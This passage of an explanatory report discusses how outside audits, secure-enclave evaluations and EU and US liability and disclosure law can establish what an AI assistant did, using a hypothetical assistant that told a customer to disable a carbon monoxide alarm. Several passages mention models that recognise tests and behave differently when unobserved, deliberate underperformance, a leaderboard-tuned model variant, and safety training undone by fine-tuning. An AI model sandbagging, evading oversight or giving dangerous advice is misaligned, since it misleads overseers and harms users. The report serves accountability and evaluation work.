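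Sometimes the earlier result came from a different model. LMArena is a website where people compare two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta reportedly submitted a variant of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was tuned to appeal to human voters, and released another version to the public. Meta had called the variant experimental in its announcement, but someone who saw only the ranking could easily assume that the ranking applied to the model they could download.

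Because the released Llama 4 had public weights, outsiders could run it themselves and compare its replies with those on the website. With a closed model, they could compare the website's replies only with those from the company's API. A difference might mean a different model, but Miao and colleagues' results show that it might also mean a different system prompt, and the company would have to say which. A claimant who wants to rely on a published score should first ask whether customers could ever buy access to the snapshot that was tested.

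### Replication after a model has gone

Scientists who use closed models in their research have the same difficulties. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies update their models continuously and sometimes withdraw old ones with little notice, so nobody can evaluate the withdrawn model or compare it with its successor. Replication is harder still because outputs vary randomly and companies let customers control only a few settings.

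Suppose a psychologist reports that a model changes its moral judgement in 60% of runs when someone rewords the question, and two years later another team finds that the model's successor does so in only 20%. The first result may have been a fluke, the models may differ, or a new filter may be intercepting some of the questions. If the company has retired the first model, researchers can't run another experiment to find out which explanation is right.

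How much this matters depends on the claim, as in Kou's distinction between repeating a performance and repeating a claim. If the psychologist claimed that language models in general are sensitive to wording, the second team's 20% is useful evidence, and tests on several other models, including some with public weights, would be better. If the claim was only about the first model, it can no longer be tested.

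The boiler customer's claim is narrow because it concerns one snapshot in one configuration on one evening. The current model's advice about alarms, whether good or bad, can't prove or refute it. Her expert has to run every comparison before the old snapshot is retired, including those that seem unnecessary at the time. After the shutdown, people can still rescore the saved replies but can't find out what the assistant would have said without the line about call-outs.

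## Obtaining outside access and judging what an audit proves

The customer's expert in the boiler case can send her message thousands of times and still not know what the developer's filters did on October 14, or whether the developer had seen the failure before release. To find out, someone from outside the company needs access to more than the public interface. Developers do give outsiders such access, but on very different terms, and the resulting reports can look much alike. An evaluator may write "We found no serious problem" after four days of testing or after four months of investigation.

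### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can see. Black-box access means sending inputs and studying the outputs, which is all the customer's expert can do. It can show that a failure happens and roughly how often, but not that it never happens, and it doesn't show which part of the system produced an output. If the assistant gives safe advice, the model may have written it, or a filter may have replaced something dangerous. A company that plans to use the model without that filter needs to know which.

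Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this problem. Casper and colleagues point out that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. If the assistant says it recommended removing the battery because the alarm was old, that explanation is more text from the same system and poor evidence of the cause.

Grey-box access also gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words. If an auditor asks about the alarm three times and gets safe advice each time, they might still see from the probabilities that the model was almost as likely to begin each reply by blaming a worn-out alarm.

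White-box access lets an auditor examine everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing a reply. The auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, and use them to find changes that push the model towards a dangerous reply, instead of guessing at wordings. Fine-tuning the model can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, so a model's refusal to answer is weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer.

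An auditor with white-box access could also study the mechanisms behind the advice in the boiler case, to find out whether the model represented the danger internally but the sales instruction overrode it, or whether it never represented the danger at all. Current methods might not settle the question, but black-box testing provides even less evidence.

None of this would reveal what the developer knew. Learning that requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which means documents, source code, training data, the findings of internal tests and help from staff. A lawyer who had to choose between the model's weights and the developer's file of complaints about safety advice should probably choose the complaints. But an auditor who has only documents can't query the model.

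Outside reviewers can still raise important concerns from documents alone. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues reviewed a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Google DeepMind had published it to argue that its models were unable to scheme, or covertly pursue aims of their own. The reviewers worked from the public version and raised new concerns that materially affected how far the safety case applied.

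### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI auditors state how much assurance they are giving, as financial auditors do. It defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether or not that conclusion favors the company. For example, a level 3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

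| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | What it can detect | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal information about that system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Most of what the company states |
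| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; full safety cases; decision records; interviews in several departments | $1 million or more | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
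| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain and give one estimate for the two highest levels together. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from wider auditing. This conflict of interest is a reason to seek other people's estimates of what audits cost and achieve, though not to reject the scheme.

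Brundage and colleagues describe the API access at level 1 as black-box, but they include the model's reasoning and its raw scores for possible next words, which they count elsewhere as grey-box information. The list of what the auditor received is therefore a more reliable guide than the report's label for the access.

The auditor reruns some of the developer's own tests only at level 2 and above. Suppose a developer claims that its model gave safe advice in 98 of 100 conversations. At level 1, an auditor can write a hundred new conversations and try them on the model supplied. To check the developer's result, the auditor needs the original questions, prompts, grading rules and logs, and enough time to work through them. The logs might also include earlier runs that the developer left out of its report. Even a perfect reproduction would show only that the developer ran the test as described.

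At level 2, the auditor also checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses. Outsiders can't do this because the equality tests described earlier need a trustworthy copy for comparison, but an auditor can record the pattern of replies from the model it tested and look for the same pattern in the public service. Brundage and colleagues count this as a limited form of continuous monitoring, which is partly why they leave it out of a short level 1 audit.

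Comparing the audited model's replies with those of the public service is cheap, so cost is a poor reason to leave the comparison out. A better reason is that level 1 auditors often test a model before release, when there is no public service to compare, or with its filters switched off, when the replies ought to differ. The auditor could return after the release, request the ordinary configuration and run the comparison then. Without it, the boiler customer's lawyer can use a level 1 report only as evidence about the model the developer gave the auditor, which may not be the one the customer used.

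An accurate audit of one model can still mislead about the developer. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for cases where, for example, the auditor examines the flagship, which has the best safeguards, while the boiler company has been using a cheaper model with weaker ones. An audit can also mislead because of configuration drift. If the developer relaxes a filter in September, an audit from June no longer describes the service. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. A lawyer who receives an audit report should look for those conditions before reading the findings.

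### What auditors were getting

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed practice up to December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. The few with more access usually got an API connection to an unreleased model, often for only days and seldom for more than a few weeks. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals, and the pilots that included access to a model's reasoning were limited, sometimes to a few fixed examples.

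Some companies limited how many requests evaluators could send, changed the model halfway through a test, or substituted a weaker one without notice when their servers were overloaded. Companies often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the evaluators' questions. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. They thought level 2 would be achievable by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it.

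Testing before release was still hurried in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the public release. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, but then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which is more than SecureBio got but half of what the standard suggests.

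These tests are shorter than a typical level 1 audit. METR's later investigation of research speed at Anthropic comes much closer to level 2 in length and access, but it concerned a single question, so it provides good evidence about how fast Anthropic's research was moving and almost none about how the company handles complaints of dangerous household advice. Level 3 requires an engagement of several years, which no audit that began after the January paper could have completed.

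### Why developers limit access

Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about sharing a model's weights. Anybody who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, and every auditor who holds a copy is another target for theft. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two leading companies. But auditors can examine a model thoroughly without holding a copy. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analyses they like on the developer's machines but can't copy the weights. The developer can also bring auditors on site and supply monitored computers. These arrangements remove most of the risk of theft, but the auditor then depends on equipment the developer controls.

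Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor can't forget what it has read, and one auditor may work for several rivals. Companies in other industries that are considering a merger handle the same problem by letting a "clean team" read the confidential files and keeping its members out of any decision where the knowledge would create a conflict. AI developers could do the same, though they would still have to trust the team, as companies already trust their accountants.

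Privacy law can restrict who may see training data and user conversations, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical material. A confidentiality agreement doesn't override these restrictions. The auditor may have to work from samples with personal details removed, and should then state what the samples couldn't show. In the boiler case, the customer could consent to releasing her own conversation, but not other customers' conversations about alarms.

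The cost of an audit matters most to small companies. A startup might abandon a product because it can't afford even a level 1 audit, whereas several million dollars a year is a minor expense for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the audit level to the risk. This is sensible, but someone then has to judge the risk before the audit.

Some developers have also argued that deep access is unnecessary. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Google was partly right about code, because the code that runs a language model reveals little about what the model has learned. The argument does not apply to weights, internal test results or complaints.

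### A test that neither side could read

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them may train on them, even by accident, and invalidate the next score. When an evaluator sends questions through an API, the developer receives them in readable form. A promise not to keep them helps only if the developer honours it and makes no mistakes.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way around this in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Outside evaluators tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model with confidential questions, without seeing its weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

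Google supplied the model, the software to run it and the cloud service. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the program that coordinated the exchange. The two evaluators were AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute. AVERI used questions held in reserve by MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

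The test depended on a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure roughly as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation. The hardware computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and sends nothing if they differ.
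3. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions and any code for analysing the replies. Both travel over encrypted connections.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, provided that a checking tool confirms that those passages use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the code after both have approved it, and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on. When it shuts down, it destroys the key to its memory.

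In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the replies and had its own staff assess them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither evaluator's questions nor the replies. This was an advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the British government's AI institute tested the idea with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a dataset, so neither had anything to lose from a leak.

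Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot did not fully follow the procedure. Google's software contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that all of it used approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code and get the same hash, because each build includes a private signing key. The hash therefore proves that the software hasn't changed, but not that it matches the published source.

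Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Enclaves protect a customer from the cloud company on the assumption that this company won't conspire with the chip's manufacturer. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so it helped certify the security of the enclave that was meant to hide the evaluators' questions from it. Nothing suggests that Google read the questions, and the pilot made doing so much harder than an ordinary API test would. But Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google can "cryptographically verify" the privacy of both sides is stronger than the technical account supports. An independent verification service would fix much of this problem.

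Even a flawless attestation only identifies the software that the enclave loaded, and that software may be unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave whose software includes a remote login service. The attestation would pass, with a correct hash and a genuine signature, but an administrator could then log in and change the code. Somebody competent still has to read the software and decide whether to trust it, and in the pilot nobody outside Google could read all of it.

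For the boiler customer, a more serious gap is that Trask and colleagues do not say whether the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers were using. The hardware attestation covered the software around the model, and nothing in the technical account connects the weights to the public service, though Google presumably had little reason to substitute another model. Tang's published hashes would help if the enclave checked the uploaded weights against them and Google's public servers attested to the same hash. An equality test between the enclave and the public API, using harmless questions, would take less work.

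The pilot is also limited as an audit. The model was thirteen months old when Google announced the test, as Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) came out on July 22, 2025. The test ran on a single processor, and Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need many connected enclaves. They report that the method worked but give no scores, so readers can't tell whether the model gave dangerous answers. The evaluators saw only the model's replies, so they had black-box access with better protection for the questions.

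That protection could still be valuable. An insurer that covers repair firms might keep a secret set of questions about gas and carbon monoxide and put them to every new snapshot. The developer could learn the questions after the first round if the insurer used an ordinary API, but an enclave would let the insurer use the same set for years and know that an improved score meant better advice. Trask and colleagues report that the computing overhead is below 5% and that the bottleneck is legal agreements and code review.

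### What a good test still can't predict

Secret questions and deep access make it harder to cheat on a test, but they don't ensure that the result applies outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. In the boiler case, testing the model alone could miss a failure that depends on the company's prompt and help pages.

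Testing the whole product would be more realistic, but it adds more variables. Anka Reuel, a Stanford AI evaluation researcher, described the result to NPR as "a mess". The auditor has to choose which prompts, documents and tools to include, and each choice narrows what the result covers. An audit of the boiler assistant would be useful evidence about that assistant but weak evidence about a bank's assistant built on the same model.

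Models' ability to recognise tests also makes auditing harder. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Access to a model's internals may help, and Brundage and colleagues say a level 2 auditor should use it to investigate deliberate underperformance, among other things. An auditor with only API access has to infer this underperformance from the model's replies.

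Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, called evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thought there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Stosz, Reuel and Patricia Paskov of AVERI, all interviewed by NPR, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so their views are not independent of one another, and their agreement with the paper does not separately confirm it.

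A failure found in an audit is usually more useful to a court than a clean result, which shows only that those auditors found no failure with the access and time they had.

### Who paid, who chose and who could cut

In an audit report, "independent" usually means that the auditor belongs to another organisation. A reader needs to know more than that, including who chose and paid the auditor. When companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron collapsed in scandal. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but they don't recommend one of these options because there is little evidence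 about which works best.

An unpaid evaluator can still benefit from its relationship with AI companies. METR, which works unpaid, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. It has also disclosed that it works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. These disclosures make METR's work more credible, because readers can take the ties into account. An evaluator that discloses nothing may have the same ties. NPR reports one estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so an expert with no connections to the industry may be hard to find.

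What an audit proves also depends on who set its scope. If the developer chose the tests, the auditor may have confirmed only that the company passed tests it picked for itself. A short deadline can narrow the scope as effectively as forbidding certain tests. SecureBio had to drop part of its plan for testing OpenAI's Astra because it had too little time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

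Before an audit report is published, the developer should be able to correct factual errors and remove details that would help someone build a weapon. If it can also delay the report until after a product launch, or cut any passage it dislikes, the published version is partly the developer's work. One remedy is for the auditor to read the full version and state publicly whether the cuts were reasonable, as METR has done for Anthropic. This statement is useful, but readers still have to trust the auditor about the missing evidence.

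The list of what the auditor requested and didn't get may be the most revealing part of a report. Brundage and colleagues want reports to state any denial of access and the reason for it. If a company refuses without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing material would have counted against the company. Financial auditors already have rules for this situation. Suppose an auditor asks the boiler assistant's developer for its complaints about safety advice, and the developer declines because searching for them would take too long. If the report mentions the refusal, the customer's lawyer can pursue it, whereas describing only the documents received would make the file look complete.

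The double-blind pilot does fairly well on some of these points, since the evaluators used questions that Google couldn't see and disclosed which code they couldn't inspect. It does less well on others because the developer, the evaluators and the maker of the software wrote the technical account together, and half of its thirty authors list Google as an affiliation. Trask is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined names Google among its early supporters. Joint authorship and ties like these are normal in an engineering write-up but would be strange in an audit report.

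### Evaluators inside the company

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. NPR describes the partnership as the first of its kind in the field and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was interested in a similar arrangement.

Evaluators with that access could solve several of the problems above. They wouldn't have to fit their work into the four days before a release. They could ask an engineer why the company had rejected a safeguard, and they might notice a model nobody had thought to mention. In the boiler case, an embedded evaluator could have seen complaints about safety advice as they arrived, months before anyone sued.

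However, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the products its evaluators will examine. Neither company addressed the conflict in its press release, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. Accenture may keep the two groups of staff apart, but outsiders cannot give it credit for that unless it publishes the rules. People who spend months in a company's offices can also come to see its problems as its staff do. It matters a great deal whether the evaluators can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, and whether Anthropic can end the arrangement if they do.

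At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Among other steps, the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The document signalled that there would be no government regulation for now.

The pledge could still help a claimant. If one of these companies never engages an auditor, a lawyer can point to its public promise and ask why. But the phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers almost every arrangement in this section, from a four-day test through an API to years of full access, and doesn't specify who pays or who may publish. SecureBio also could not have assessed a whole company's safety practices in four days. A developer could make the pledge stronger evidence in court by naming its auditor, publishing the contract and committing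 to level 2.

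## How law turns the evidence into responsibility

A developer that promises to hire an auditor can still decide how much the auditor sees. Courts and legislatures can override that decision. They can order a company to hand over records, treat a missing fact as proven, require reports before anything goes wrong, or penalise a company for misdescribing its product. How much these powers help the customer in the boiler case depends on where she lives, what harm she suffered and when the assistant went on the market.

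### The new Product Liability Directive

The most useful rules for an injured consumer in Europe are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not what the developer knew or should have done. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

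The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and member states must write it into national law. The accident in the boiler case happened in October and falls under the 1985 directive, which has no equivalent rules on disclosure or presumptions. Suppose instead that the boiler company launches its assistant in January 2027 and the same accident follows.

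An older assistant might also come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explain how to read its articles, treat a substantially modified product as newly supplied on the day of the change. A new snapshot could count as a substantial modification if it altered the assistant's performance in a way the first risk assessment had not foreseen and made it more dangerous. A dated record of snapshots could therefore determine which law applies.

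The recitals also treat software as a product, even when people use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. But they exclude information, such as the content of e-books, from what counts as a product. The developer could argue that the customer was harmed by information, as if she had followed bad advice in a book. Her lawyer would answer that the assistant produced the advice by running, and that the recitals expressly mention damage software causes "through its execution". The lawyer's reading seems better, because the developer's would exclude most of what chatbots do from a directive that names AI systems, though a court could still disagree.

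Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

The hospitalised customer can claim under the directive, but a customer who loses €400 because the assistant recommends the wrong part cannot, since the directive excludes purely financial loss. It also excludes privacy violations and discrimination, unless they lead to damage on its list. A firm cannot claim under it if an AI agent deletes its customer database. All of these claimants may have claims under other laws, but the directive's rules on evidence would not apply to those claims.

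In the boiler case, the boiler company is the assistant's manufacturer, and the developer is probably a component manufacturer. If both are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from either one, and no contract between the two companies can reduce what she is owed. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. This removes much of the many-hands problem for the customer, because the companies settle their shares between themselves.

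### The boiler case with full logs

The customer should sue both companies, because the directive's disclosure rule applies to defendants, while national law governs evidence held by anyone else. Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her screenshot, the hospital's records and an expert's report of 30 failures in 1,000 runs should be enough.

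The court then requires each company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. She could ask the boiler company for its prompt and help pages, and the developer for the snapshot, the filter decisions and any earlier complaints that sales instructions weakened safety warnings. If the filter decisions are scattered across several systems, the court can require the developer to compile them into a new document. If the developer objects that some of this evidence is a trade secret, the court can restrict who reads it or who attends the hearing.

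Suppose the logs show that the assistant received the line about call-outs and the article on worn-out alarms, and that no filter intervened. These records help her prove the defect. Once she has proved it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the defect caused her injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury, unless the other side disproves the link. One would expect an assistant that tells people to disable their alarms to cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

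Full logs can also help the developer, because a component manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. If the assistant fails 40 times in 500 with the boiler company's prompt and once without it, the developer has a respectable argument that the defect came from the company's design. It loses that argument if the assistant still fails 38 times without the prompt. Even the first result might not be enough, because a court judging whether the model was defective has to consider the model's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes ordinary instructions to save money.

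Proof that the defect arose after launch would help the developer less. This is normally a defence, but not when the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control.

### The boiler case with no logs

If the developer has the records and withholds them despite the disclosure duty, the court presumes the product was defective. If the developer deleted them after 30 days under its ordinary policy, the outcome is much less clear. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a deleted conversation is probably no longer at anyone's disposal. The customer's lawyer should therefore write to both companies on the first day and ask them to preserve everything. A company that kept deleting records after such a letter would be in a worse position, though national law would determine the consequences.

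The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to the recitals, this includes a product that cannot log its operation as EU or national law requires. The customer would first have to find a rule that requires logging for an ordinary support assistant, and there may be none.

Another presumption applies when an obvious malfunction causes the damage during ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes, the example given in the recitals. The assistant's record of usually giving good advice would be a weak objection, because most bottles don't explode either. The developer would do better to argue that without logs the parties can dispute everything the assistant received before it replied, whereas nobody disputes what happened to the bottle.

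Under Article 10, the court also presumes the defect, the causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulty in proving them and can show that they are likely. This is a lower standard than the high degree of probability that national law often demands. The recitals list machine learning among the reasons why proof may be too difficult, and they do not require her to explain how the AI system works. Repeated failures on the same snapshot would be good evidence for the presumption. If the developer has retired the snapshot, she has little evidence beyond her screenshot.

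The defendants can rebut each of these presumptions, but only with evidence. Without logs, the developer can no longer prove what the boiler company's prompt was that evening, so it may be unable to show that the prompt caused the failure.

### Twenty million conversations

In the United States, parties to a lawsuit can demand evidence from each other through discovery, and a copyright case against OpenAI shows how much evidence a court can order a developer to hand over. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and the case is now part of a group of 16 lawsuits. On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. She refused to reconsider in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI then objected to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld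 the order on January 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. This would have exposed far fewer users, but it would have let OpenAI choose the search method. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* explains that the publishers wanted experts to look beyond exact copies and study how often ChatGPT invented statements and attributed them to news outlets. The experts could not calculate that rate from hits chosen by OpenAI, because they would also need the conversations without false attributions.

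The privacy objection is serious because the people in those conversations are not parties to the case, and removing names does not always hide who is speaking. Reuters (2025) quotes OpenAI's complaint that the demand "disregards long-standing privacy protections". According to Law360, Judge Wang found that OpenAI had not shown why its own "exhaustive de-identification" and the existing court orders were inadequate. This is a good response to the company, but it relies on OpenAI's assurance about how well it removed the identifying details. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, replied that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data. Yet if OpenAI had deleted the conversations, the publishers would have had nothing to examine. Judge Wang had already ordered the company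 in May 2025 to preserve its logs.

A similar order would be most useful to the boiler customer for finding other people who had asked about alarms. Her lawyer could ask for conversations that mention carbon monoxide, plus a random sample of the rest to check that the search had not missed many. This would answer her question while exposing far fewer strangers' conversations.

### Records that regulators can demand

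Disclosure in court comes after the harm and covers only records that already exist. Regulators can require a company to create some records before any harm occurs.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model and give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the documentation is not enough to judge whether a developer complies, the Commission can test the model itself. In the boiler case, the company that built the assistant should have received a useful description of the model's limits. The customer has no right under the Act to see the developer's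 documentation, but her lawyer can name it in an Article 9 request, which makes it hard for the developer to claim that it doesn't exist.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of those risks, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report, so a claimant who cites one may be citing a document that state law required. However, the section does not require the card to identify the snapshot or configuration that the developer tested.

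The section lets developers remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator may be able to recover a passage the public never saw. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes these summaries as confidential.

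Neither the published reports nor the confidential summaries would cover the boiler accident. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply fully without mentioning household advice.

SB 53 also leaves the checking mostly to the developer. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar approach. The objection to both laws in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is that companies still write the standards and judge whether they have met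 them. Gallagher also reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's counterargument that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. That is a reason for legislators not to write the technical tests, but an independent body could still check whether a company had followed its own standards.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

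### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first prominent dispute under SB 53 began within weeks, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI treated it as its first model to reach the "High" cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this level required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

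In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI defends itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". It says it meant to require the safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It then argues that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it has no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. It describes the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government institute found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work, but the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate set tested by Irregular, a security firm. OpenAI had set no threshold for deciding whether improved autonomy counts as long-range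 autonomy.

SB 53 treats the two possible violations differently. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the card, which makes it harder to accuse the company of misleading anyone. The same section contains no such exemption for the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a court decided that the framework plainly required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading would not necessarily be a defense.

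Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubt before the release. SB 53 partly supports this argument, because it gives a developer that materially modifies its framework 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If the note in the system card changed the commitment instead of explaining it, the note alone would not have met that requirement.

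The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July safety experts were still questioning OpenAI's use of the misalignment safeguards. The public therefore has an allegation and a reply, but no ruling.

### One error in 100,000

In an older case, the Texas attorney general investigated an AI developer under the state's consumer protection law, without needing an AI statute. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that at least four Texas hospitals used the software. The attorney general announced a settlement on September 18, 2024.

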